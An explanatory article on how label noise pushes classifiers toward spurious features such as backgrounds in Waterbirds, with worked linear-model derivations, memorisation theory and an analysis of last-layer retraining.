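# Spurious features, label noise and unsupervised representations: when label-free features make classifiers more robust

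## What are spurious features, label noise and unsupervised representations?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers learn from examples already marked with the correct category, called the label. The usual training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the program's internal numbers to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Anything in the input that predicts the label helps reduce that error, whether or not it is relevant. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can get nearly every training picture right by telling green scenes from beige ones. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. They informally define a correlation as spurious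 when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a more serious, real case in which networks learned to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from metal tokens specific to each hospital.

Labels can also be wrong. Errors in the labels weaken their link to the relevant feature, and a misleading feature may become the better predictor. Research on spurious features mostly assumes correct labels, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still describes the overlap of the two problems as largely underexplored. One proposed protection is to give the classifier some features learned without labels.

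### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the image set that much of this research uses. They took photographs from CUB, a collection of birds sorted by species, cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

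| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background therefore agrees with the bird in 4,555 of 4,795 images, and 240 images are exceptions.

The bird's shape is the core feature here and the background is the spurious one. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) defines a feature as core if the distribution of the label given that feature is the same in training and in use, and as spurious otherwise. Among training images with a water background, 85% show a waterbird. In the test set, where Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water, the figure is 22%. The relationship between background and label therefore changes from training to test, while a waterbird's shape indicates a waterbird in both.

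A rule based only on the background would score 95% on the training images but get all 240 exceptions wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) with ERM, it classified every training image correctly. On test images it averaged 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but reached 60.0% on its worst group. They used the four groups in the table above, while Ye and colleagues use only two, one per background, arguing that sorting images by label makes little sense when the labels may be wrong. Worst-group figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

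### Random errors and errors that depend on the image

Label noise means that some recorded labels differ from the true ones. In its simplest form, random noise, each label flips with the same probability, whatever the picture shows. Jo and colleagues treat this as a special case of a model in which each group *g* has its own error rate η<sub>g</sub>. In what they call subgroup-concentrated noise, some groups have a positive rate and the rest have a rate of zero.

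Human labeling mistakes are rarely random. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds are labeled as waterbirds because their species names are similar, and it provides a corrected version of the dataset. CUB, the collection underlying Waterbirds, also has wrong species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained classification (telling apart categories that look alike), used a corrected set and dropped 119 images whose true species was not in CUB's list. Most confusions between species would do no harm in Waterbirds, since mistaking one gull for another still gives "waterbird". The harmful mistakes label a landbird as a waterbird or the reverse, and how likely they are depends on the bird.

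Two quantities describe what such errors do. Core noise is how far the recorded label departs from what the core feature implies, and spurious noise is how far the spurious feature departs from the recorded label in training. For categories, both are percentages. In linear models, where the label is a number, both are variances, written *a* for core noise and *s* for spurious noise. Waterbirds with correct labels has core noise of 0% and spurious noise of 5%. (This ignores the few naming errors.)

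*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes that arrangement, with core features perfectly informative in training and spurious ones imperfectly so, as one of the most canonical cases in the field. A classifier then needs the core feature to get the examples right where the spurious feature fails. Wrong labels can make the spurious feature the better predictor of the training labels. Suppose the bird agrees with 90% of the recorded labels and the background with 95%. A classifier that follows the bird then makes twice as many errors on those labels as one that follows the background. ERM minimizes this error, which now favors the background, even though the bird is still the only reliable guide to the true label.

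How easily could that happen? It depends a great deal on which labels are wrong, as some arithmetic on the group sizes makes plain.

| Wrong labels in the training set | Bird agrees with record | Background agrees with record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| 10% of all labels, at random | 90% | 86% |
| Half of the 240 exceptions, nothing else | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| All 240 exceptions and 240 other images | 90% | 95% |

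Random label flips make both features less predictive. The bird's lead shrinks from five points to four, and it would disappear only at a flip rate of one half. Errors concentrated on the exceptions do much more harm. If an annotator who could not make out the bird guessed from the scenery, the mistakes would all fall on the exceptions, and 120 such mistakes, 2.5% of the training set, would make the two features equally predictive.

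The 90-against-95 case in the last row is more extreme than it sounds. Ye and colleagues add noise to Waterbirds by dividing the label flips equally between images whose background matches the bird and images whose background does not. This holds spurious noise at 5% while core noise rises in steps to 10%. But only 5% of the images have mismatched backgrounds, so at 10% core noise the equal division flips practically all of them. Nearly every waterbird on land is labeled a landbird in training, and nearly every landbird on water is labeled a waterbird. No other choice of labels to flip gives the same two percentages. Results at this setting therefore concern severe, image-dependent label errors and should not be read as results about 10% random noise.

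Random label flips can make a spurious feature more predictive of the recorded label than the real feature is, if the spurious feature follows the recorded label instead of the true one. Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, is an example. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes a procedure that flips 25% of the labels at random, then assigns colours based on the flipped labels. The digit's shape agrees with the recorded label 75% of the time, and the colour agrees at least 80% of the time. Something similar might happen if a hospital marked its scans according to the diagnosis on file, since the mark would repeat any error in the file.

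### CelebA and Dominoes

CelebA, one of two other image sets that recur alongside Waterbirds, consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and gender is the spurious feature. The correlation was already present in the photographs rather than created by combining images. Kirichenko and colleagues give the shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, and a classifier that relies on gender goes wrong on this small group. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy under ordinary training.

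Gender is a poor predictor of hair colour in the full set because so many women are not blond. Ye and colleagues made it a strong predictor by keeping only 4,053 of the 71,629 non-blond women, which lowers spurious noise to about 6%. Their test images have nearly the same correlation, so a classifier that relies on gender can still do well on average, and only its worst-group performance is likely to reveal this reliance.

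Dominoes is a wholly artificial dataset. Each image stacks a small photograph of a car or truck from the CIFAR-10 dataset above a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, though Kirichenko and colleagues put the digit on top. The vehicle is the core feature and the digit is the spurious one. Without added noise, all 5,000 cars in the training set appear above a 0 and all 5,000 trucks above a 1. The digits in the test images are random.

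Dominoes allows core noise and spurious noise to be controlled separately. Ye and colleagues randomly flip a chosen share of the vehicle labels and a chosen share of the digit labels, then join photographs to digits with matching labels, whether or not those labels are correct. Core noise and spurious noise can each be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, which gives 25 combinations. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the images already exist, so spurious noise is fixed and only core noise can vary. Dominoes is therefore a cleaner test of how the two noises trade off, but it is less realistic.

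### Representations, with and without labels

The layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a final linear layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each category. In a ResNet-50, the list has 2,048 entries. The network can go wrong because the representation lacks the core feature or because the final layer gives that feature too little weight.

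Last-layer retraining addresses faulty weights in the final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network by ERM, then replace only its final layer. They fit the new layer on a small set of images in which the groups are equally common, so the background no longer predicts the bird. This is quick and takes little compute, but the new layer can only reweight features the representation already contains.

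Wrong labels can also damage the representation, because ERM trains every layer on the same labels. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) measured how much random label errors change the corrections that training makes at each depth of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 images. The effect was largest in the late layers, which feed the final one. As the error rate went from 20% to 80%, the size of the change divided by the size of the correction under clean labels rose from 1.57 to 2.05 in an early block of layers and from 1.83 to 3.83 in a late one.

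An unsupervised representation avoids this route because it is computed without the labels, so relabelling every bird would not change it. The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. For example, each photograph could be plotted as a point using two numbers, the blueness of its left edge and the blueness of its right edge. Lakes are blue on both sides and forests on neither, so the points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component runs along the length of the cloud, and the second runs across it at a right angle. If both measurements have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it, so the position along the diagonal alone keeps 90% of the variation. With 2,048 measurements the procedure is the same, and the user keeps as many of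 the leading directions as seem useful.

The example also shows that PCA does not in itself protect against the background, since the direction it keeps describes the scenery, which is the spurious feature in Waterbirds. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that spurious features tend to lie along directions of large variance and that linear classifiers tend to favour those directions. In their artificial data, where the spurious feature has five times the scale of the core feature, an ordinary classifier relied heavily on the spurious one. Rescaling all directions to equal variance, again without labels, reduced this reliance. PCA may still help in a narrower way, because a core feature that varies enough from picture to picture will remain among the leading directions however bad the labels are. A final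 layer trained later with better information can then use that feature, though a core feature that varies little may be lost.

In this research, "unsupervised" means only that features are learned without the task's own labels. Ye and colleagues apply PCA to the output of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and they note that PCA on an untrained network would not work. Their method, Freeze then Train, freezes some PCA features and trains the remaining features with labels. Contrastive learning, another family of methods, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021) observes that label noise "should be irrelevant" for self-supervised training of this kind.

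That holds only for the features. Fitting the final layer still takes labels, and in the experiments of Ye and colleagues these are noisy too (only the test labels are clean). Ignoring labels when learning features also has a drawback, because correct labels are the best available guide to which of the many things that vary in a photograph matter for the task. The question is whether features learned without labels keep information that the network would have discarded if trained on faulty ones, and how faulty the labels must be for this benefit to outweigh the lost guidance.

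## Why does label noise push a supervised classifier towards spurious features?

Label noise can push a classifier towards a spurious feature in two ways. If the spurious feature correlates with the errors in the recorded labels, it carries information about those labels that the core feature lacks, and a larger training set does not change this. If the labels are wrong at random, the problem arises when there are too few examples and the model is large enough to memorise them.

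### A spurious feature that copies the errors

Ye and colleagues describe the copying case with a linear model in which the label is a number. A simplified version has one core signal, *c*, and one spurious feature, *z*. The core signal has variance *v* across examples. The recorded label is *y* = *c* + *e*, where *e* is core noise with variance *a*. During training, *z* = *y* + *u*, where *u* is spurious noise with variance *s*. At deployment, the spurious feature no longer depends on the label, and *z* = *u*. The variables *c*, *e* and *u* are independent and have mean zero.

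For instance, *c* could be the severity of a lung disease as it appears on a scan, *y* the score a doctor enters in the patient's file, and *z* a priority number that a clerk copies from the file and stamps on the scan. If the doctor's score is two points too high, the stamp will be about two points too high as well. The stamp therefore predicts the doctor's mistake, but nothing in the image of the lungs does.

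A linear predictor gives some weight *k* to the core signal and some weight *w* to the spurious feature, so its output is *kc* + *wz*. Subtracting that from the label and substituting the definitions above gives its error on a training example:

(1 − *w* − *k*)*c* + (1 − *w*)*e* − *wu*

Because the three parts are independent, the average squared error is the sum of their separate contributions:

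(1 − *w* − *k*)²*v* + (1 − *w*)²*a* + *w*²*s*

The core weight *k* appears only in the first term, and setting *k* = 1 − *w* makes that term zero. What remains, (1 − *w*)²*a* + *w*²*s*, is smallest when (1 − *w*)*a* = *ws*. The best training predictor therefore has

- core weight *k* = *s*/(*a* + *s*)
- spurious weight *w* = *a*/(*a* + *s*)

and its average squared error is *as*/(*a* + *s*). This is Lemma 1 of Ye and colleagues, who prove it for many core and spurious measurements at once and who halve the error because they define the loss as half the squared error.

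The classifier combines the core signal and the spurious feature as a surveyor would combine two imperfect measurements of the same distance, giving more weight to the more precise one. The core signal differs from the recorded label by an error of variance *a*, and the spurious feature by an error of variance *s*. This weighting is sensible for predicting recorded labels. It fails only because the recorded label is the wrong target and the spurious feature will later stop predicting the label. The weights don't depend on the variance *v*, so a strong core signal doesn't protect the classifier.

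In the table below, the spurious noise has variance *s* = 0.05 and the core signal has variance *v* = 1. The last column gives the average squared error in predicting the core signal once the spurious feature has become pure noise, which equals *w*²(*v* + *s*).

| Core noise *a* | Core weight | Spurious weight | Training error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
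| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.67 |

With *a* = 0.2, the predictor is not much better in use than one that always outputs zero, which would have an error of 1. This is hard to see from the training error, which is still only 0.04. A predictor using the core signal alone would have a training error of 0.2, so it would look five times worse. Any core noise above zero also gives the spurious feature some weight. At *a* = 0.01, the core signal's error variance is a fifth of the spurious feature's, but the spurious feature still gets a sixth of the weight.

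Ye and colleagues also find the lemma encouraging because it shows that using both features lowers the training error more than using the spurious feature alone. Training therefore favours keeping some weight on the core feature, even when the spurious one is easier to learn. Last-layer retraining depends a good deal on how small that weight can get before it causes trouble.

This effect depends on the spurious feature following the recorded label, including its mistakes. Suppose the clerk had looked at the scan and never opened the file. Then *z* = *c* + *u*, and the error on a training example becomes (1 − *w* − *k*)*c* + *e* − *wu*. The weights cannot reduce the part due to *e*, and any weight on *z* only adds noise, so the best spurious weight is zero for every value of *a*.

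Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this second arrangement for high-dimensional inputs. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they keep an input's background but replace the object with an unrelated one, for instance a boat on blue water with a truck, and check whether the model's output still agrees with the label "boat". For ordinary linear regression with enough data to determine the weights, this reliance is zero on average over the label noise, however large the noise is.

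Reliance on the spurious feature stops being zero when Bombari and Mondelli add a ridge penalty, a common penalty proportional to the sum of the model's squared weights. If the core and spurious features are nearly identical, a weight of 1 on the core feature gives a sum of 1, while a weight of ½ on each gives only ½, so the penalty favours splitting the weight between them. They prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty in the normal way therefore produces a model that relies partly on the spurious feature. Noisier labels usually require a heavier penalty, so label noise could still increase this reliance indirectly.

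Qiao and Low (2024) show a similar result for classifiers in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, where labels flip at random with a probability below one half. They show that with unlimited data, the classifier that is best for the true labels also minimises the training loss on the noisy ones, and a spurious feature cannot predict the noisy labels any better. This fits the earlier arithmetic for Waterbirds, where the bird still predicted the label better than the background did after random flips, but by a smaller margin.

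Random flips should therefore be harmless, given enough photographs. But the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did badly on its worst group despite a perfect training score, even though the labels were essentially correct. Memorisation can explain this failure, but copied errors cannot, because Lemma 1 gives the background a weight of zero when core noise is zero.

### A model that memorises the exceptions

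Every photograph has unique details, such as the position of a twig or the grain of the image. A model with enough weights can use these details to give the right answer for a training image without learning anything that applies to other images.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the effect of memorisation in a simulation with correct labels. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and they scale it up by a factor of five so that the model learns it sooner than the core feature. They then train the same linear classifier with and without a set of random values unique to each example. Without those values, the classifier first learns the spurious feature, which gets the 90% right. It can only get the remaining examples right by shifting weight onto the core feature, and once it does, it classifies new examples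 well. With the random values, it can memorise the exceptions instead. Its training loss then goes to zero, and no error remains to push it towards the core feature.

Their theorem shows that, with a large training set, both classifiers reach perfect training accuracy, but on new examples the one that cannot memorise is almost always right, while the other almost always follows the spurious feature. The theorem assumes that each example contains many random values and that the spurious feature's scale is sufficiently large. The spurious feature can be only weakly correlated with the label, since it needs to agree with just over 50.1% of the training labels.

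Deep networks appear to do something similar. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of minority examples (where the spurious feature points to the wrong label) to a small portion of a network's neurons. The network scores well on these examples in training but poorly on new ones of the same kind.

Qiao and Low study how wrong labels, which add a second set of examples to memorise, affect whether a classifier relies on core or spurious features. Their classifier is linear. Its inputs contain core features, spurious features that agree with the true label in a share γ of training examples, and a very large number of random nuisance features that are irrelevant to the task. Labels flip at random with probability η. The nuisance features outnumber the training examples, so the classifier can fit any set of labels.

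Suppose two classifiers both fit the training set perfectly. One uses the core features and memorises the examples those features get wrong, and the other does the same with the spurious features. The training loss doesn't distinguish between them, but gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the loss, favours some perfect fits over others. When some linear classifier can get every training example right, logistic regression (a standard way of fitting such a classifier) drifts towards the one that needs the smallest weights to keep every example a fixed distance from the decision boundary. The size of the weights is measured by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, so comparing the two classifiers' norms is enough to tell which one training favours.

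A classifier memorises an example by adding a small multiple of that example's own nuisance features to its weights. With thousands of random nuisance features, the nuisance feature vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their contributions to the squared norm of the weights add up. Each memorised example adds about the same amount, which Qiao and Low call *C*.

Now count the examples. The core-based classifier gets every true label right and has to memorise only the mislabelled examples, of which there are *n*η in a training set of size *n*. The spurious classifier has to memorise two kinds:

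- minority examples with correct labels, a share (1 − γ)(1 − η)
- majority examples with wrong labels, a share γη

A minority example with a wrong label costs the spurious classifier nothing, since the background already points to the recorded label. The total comes to *n*(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η), and subtracting *n*η leaves *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) as the number of extra examples the spurious classifier must memorise. For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99 the numbers are:

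| Labels flipped | Core-based classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Most of the added burden is the same for both classifiers. They differ on the ten minority examples, where each flipped label turns an example that favoured the core feature into one that favours the background.

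Saving a few memorised examples is the core-based classifier's advantage. Its disadvantage is that core features are usually harder to use, as a bird's shape is more complicated than a patch of blue, and so need larger weights. Theorem 4.2 weighs one against the other. The spurious classifier has the smaller norm, with high probability, if the extra squared weight that the core features need is at least

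*n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)*C*

The factors work as follows.

- *n* is the number of training examples. Doubling it doubles the number of exceptions that the spurious classifier has to memorise, which favours the core features.
- 1 − γ is the share of minority examples. As it approaches zero there is nothing left in the training set to tell the spurious feature from a core one, and the easier feature wins.
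- 1 − 2η is what remains of the minority group's influence after flips. It equals 1 with correct labels, 0.8 at 10% noise and zero at 50%, where the labels have become coin tosses.
- *C* is the cost of memorising one example. If memorising is cheap, having more of it to do is not much of a drawback, and the spurious classifier benefits.

A model with more nuisance features is more likely to memorise, because *C* falls as the number of these features grows. Qiao and Low write *C* as β²*d*σ², where *d* is the number of nuisance features, σ² is their variance and β is the multiple added to the weights. The β needed to move an example's score by a given amount is inversely proportional to *d*σ², so *C* decreases as *d* increases, even though the formula multiplies by *d*.

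Suppose using the core features takes as much extra squared weight as memorising six examples. In the table above, the core-based classifier memorises ten fewer examples than the spurious one with clean labels and eight fewer at 10% noise, so it needs less squared weight in total. At 25% noise it memorises only five fewer, so the spurious classifier needs less. With 2,000 examples, the difference at 25% noise would be ten, and the core-based classifier would again need less.

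### The simulation

Qiao and Low tested this by training logistic regression on data with five core and five spurious features, all equally noisy, plus 3,000 nuisance features. They used the table's values of γ = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000. With correct labels, the classifier did almost perfectly on new minority examples, although only about ten of its training examples belonged to that group. As the flip rate increased, error rose far more on the minority group than on the majority group. More training examples lowered the error on both groups, even with the label noise still present.

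They also trained the two pure classifiers and compared their norms. With correct labels, the core-based classifier had the smaller norm, but the order reversed as noise increased. The gap between the weights on the core and spurious features changed comparatively little, so most of the reversal came from the weights used for memorising, as the theorem requires. A classifier that could use all the features moved closer to the spurious one. The results hardly changed when they scrambled the inputs so that core and spurious features were no longer in separate columns.

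This classifier coped well with clean labels, while the one in Bayat and colleagues' simulation failed on them. The scale of the spurious feature probably accounts for much of the difference. A feature five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight to produce the same output, and so a twenty-fifth of the squared weight. Using the core feature therefore requires a much larger squared weight, which pushes the classifier towards the spurious feature even without label noise. When the two features have the same scale, as in Qiao and Low's setup, the label flips push it that way.

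The theorem has limits, some of which Qiao and Low state. It compares a classifier that uses only spurious features with one that uses only core features, but a mixture of spurious and partly learned core features probably has a smaller norm than either. The theorem therefore gives a reason why training will not settle on the purely core-based solution, but little indication of how much of the core feature the classifier keeps. It also assumes that the core features need at least as much weight as the spurious ones. That is plausible for birds and backgrounds but less obvious for hair colour and gender in CelebA, where gender, the spurious feature, may well be harder to recognise than hair colour.

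### How the two effects differ

Copied errors give the spurious feature the larger share of the weight only if the core feature is the noisier predictor of the recorded labels, with *a* greater than *s*. Memorisation can push the classifier towards the spurious feature even when this condition doesn't hold. In the simulation, the features are equally noisy, and the core feature predicts the recorded labels better at every flip rate below one half. At 10% noise, its lead is 0.8 of a percentage point, which is too small to offset the larger weights, so the classifier still drifts towards the spurious feature.

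More data also affects the two cases differently. The number of examples does not appear in *s*/(*a* + *s*), so collecting ten times as many scans from a hospital with a copying clerk would not change the weights. Under memorisation, it would multiply the core feature's advantage by ten.

The way a researcher adds label noise largely determines which effect is present in an experiment. The copying model applies directly to the Dominoes images of Ye and colleagues, and it nearly fits their noisy version of Waterbirds, where the flips are concentrated on images with mismatched backgrounds. Plain random flips on Waterbirds leave the background tied to the true bird, so any extra reliance on the background must come from the limits of the data and the training. In a real dataset, an annotator who guesses from the scenery would produce copied errors, and training on a finite dataset of that kind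 would also lead to memorisation.

### When during training the harm occurs

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse a small two-layer network whose inputs consist of a signal that determines the true label and random noise unique to each example. They prove that training has two stages. The network first learns the signal from the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled examples to their true class. Later, as the loss approaches zero, it memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels by fitting the noise unique to those examples. On test inputs that reuse noise from the training set, its error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' label-flip rates.

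The same sequence appeared in a VGG network (an older type of image classifier) trained on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled images first dropped, then climbed to 100%. Maps of the pixels that contributed to the predictions for those images showed wings and the outlines of cars at epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). By epochs 81 and 121, the maps had become messy and included background noise.

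Han and colleagues call these late-learned details spurious features, but they correspond to the nuisance features above. Their data contain nothing like a water background that correlates with the label across many pictures. The study therefore supports the part of Qiao and Low's account about memorisation, but does not test the competition between core and spurious features.

That gap affects the two remedies it recommends. One is to stop training at the end of the first stage, which guarantees a low test error in its model. In the simulation of Bayat and colleagues, however, the classifier learned the spurious feature first, so stopping early enough to prevent memorisation might mean stopping before the core feature had any weight. The other remedy is to keep only examples with a small loss, on the grounds that mislabelled ones have a large loss at the end of the first stage. Jo and colleagues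 note that minority examples tend to have a large loss too, so this filter could discard the examples that show the background doesn't reliably predict the label.

Wrong labels also have to stay wrong to do this kind of damage. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) start from correct labels and flip a new, small random selection at every training step. They prove that when the signal is weak compared with the noise in the inputs, ordinary training fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies at least 24% of new examples, while training with the changing flips brings the test error close to zero. This is plausibly because a memorised answer becomes confidently wrong when its label flips, and the large correction that follows keeps memorisation from building up, while the signal survives because all the examples share it. A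 mistake in a dataset is the same on every pass, so the network has time to memorise it.

That takes far fewer steps if the network has already been trained on ImageNet, particularly when altered copies of the images are added to the training set. Qiao and Low found that memorisation of noisy labels was less severe under these conditions on Waterbirds, despite the strong spurious correlation. They give this as one possible reason why ordinary training does better on real image benchmarks than one would expect from their simulation.

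## When can retraining the last layer recover the core features?

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then testing them on birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
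|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any exceptions and did very badly on ordinary pictures. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. All four networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same on Dominoes without pretraining. They fitted a new linear classifier to the network's representation to test whether it could still pick out the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the new classifier reached nearly the best achievable accuracy. When the digit always matched, the original network scored 0% on its worst group, but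 the new classifier still did well if the core feature was another digit or an item of clothing. It did less well with cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1.

They concluded that the fault lies mostly in the final layer, which gives the spurious feature too much weight.

### The procedure and its cost

Their version of last-layer retraining, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows.

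1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the representation of each image in a held-out set.
3. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these images, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero.
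5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, with the groups weighted as in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps with most pictures under that weighting. On CivilComments, a text dataset where the task is to spot toxic comments and the spurious features are mentions of religion, race or gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%.

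Once the representations are available, refitting the layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The main burden is collecting data, since someone has to label the held-out images and record which group each belongs to. The smallest held-out group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so each balanced set contains only 532. The penalty in step 4 matters because this is far fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the representation.

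Some earlier studies found that retraining helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the representation but did not find one. In their experiments, retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, and large improvements when the balance was better. Methods that appeared to work without group annotations turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One of these, from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), automatically selects informative examples and comes close to Deep Feature Reweighting with no group annotations and under 3% of the held-out class labels. Selecting examples this way becomes risky when some labels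 are wrong.

### When one feature mixes core and spurious parts

The new final layer can only reweight and add up the features it receives. Suppose the network has learned a single useful feature, *c* + *rz*, which mixes the core signal and the spurious feature in the ratio 1 to *r*. In the linear model of the previous section, the spurious feature is pure noise in use, with variance *s*. Retraining chooses a multiplier *k* for the mixed feature, and half the average squared error in predicting the label is then

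½[*a* + (1 − *k*)²*v* + *k*²*r*²*s*]

This is smallest at *k* = *v*/(*v* + *r*²*s*), where it equals

½[*a* + *v*·*r*²*s*/(*v* + *r*²*s*)]

Half of *a* is unavoidable, because nothing in the image predicts the mistakes in the labels. The rest comes from the mixture. Moving *k* towards 1 recovers more of the core signal but scales up the spurious noise by the same amount.

Supervised training sets the ratio *r* to *a*/*s*, because by Lemma 1 the best training predictor weights the core and spurious features in the proportion *s* to *a*. With *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, the network's output is 0.2*c* + 0.8*z*. To restore the core signal fully, the new layer would have to multiply this output by five, giving *c* + 4*z*, whose spurious part would add noise of variance 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. The best compromise is to multiply by about 2.8, which recovers 56% of the core signal.

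The table keeps *s* = 0.05 and *v* = 1. "Core error" is the error in use, as defined in the previous section. The last column is the total error after retraining divided by the unavoidable part.

| Core noise *a* | Ratio *r* | Core error before retraining | Core error after retraining | Total error ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
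| 0.2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 2.7 |

Retraining removes more than 90% of the core error in the top row, about a third at *a* = 0.2, and almost none in the bottom row. (The last column falls at the end only because the unavoidable error has grown so large.)

This assumes that the network has only one mixture of the core feature *c* and the spurious feature *z*. If it also had a feature that mixed them in a different ratio, the new layer could combine the two so that the spurious part cancels. For example, 2(*c* + *z*) − (*c* + 2*z*) = *c*. Adding principal components to the supervised features is one way to supply this second mixture.

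### Two theorems about supervised features

Ye and colleagues extend this reasoning to networks with many features. Their network has two linear layers. The first turns the inputs into a smaller number of features, and the second, which retraining later replaces, takes a weighted sum of them. Stacking linear layers adds no expressive power, but it lets training determine which features the new final layer can use. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, and assume unlimited data for both training and retraining, so memorisation plays no part. They also assume that the core signal lies along directions whose variance exceeds both kinds of noise.

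Theorem 1 covers the case where *a* is below *s*. After retraining, the error is at most

(1 + *a*/*s*) × *a*/2

plus a term that disappears as training continues, provided the network's overall weights don't shrink to zero along the way. Here *a*/2 is the lowest error any predictor can reach. If core noise is a tenth of spurious noise, retraining therefore ends up no more than 10% above the optimum.

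In the proof, retraining only scales up the old final layer. Multiplying the trained weights by (*a* + *s*)/*s* restores the core signal to full strength, and the error in use is then at most the training error times the square of that factor. Since the training error is ½*as*/(*a* + *s*), this gives the bound ½*a*(*a* + *s*)/*s*. Retraining can achieve a lower error by restoring the signal to less than full strength. In the one-feature case, the exact ratio of the error after retraining to the optimum is 1 + *va*/(*vs* + *a*²), which approaches the bound when the core signal is strong. A strong core signal doesn't help here either, because a large *v* makes it worthwhile to amplify the feature along with its noise.

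Theorem 2 gives a lower bound for the case where *a* exceeds *s*. Once training has converged, the error after retraining is at least the optimum multiplied by

1 + (*a*/2*s*) × a factor no greater than 1

To get the factor, take the variance of the core inputs in their weakest direction, multiply it by the square of the first layer's weakest response to the core inputs, and divide by twice the spurious noise; if the result is above 1, the factor is 1. (The last line of the appendix proof prints the norm of the core covariance matrix where the theorem has the norm of its inverse. The derivation leading up to it supports the theorem's version, which is the one described here.)

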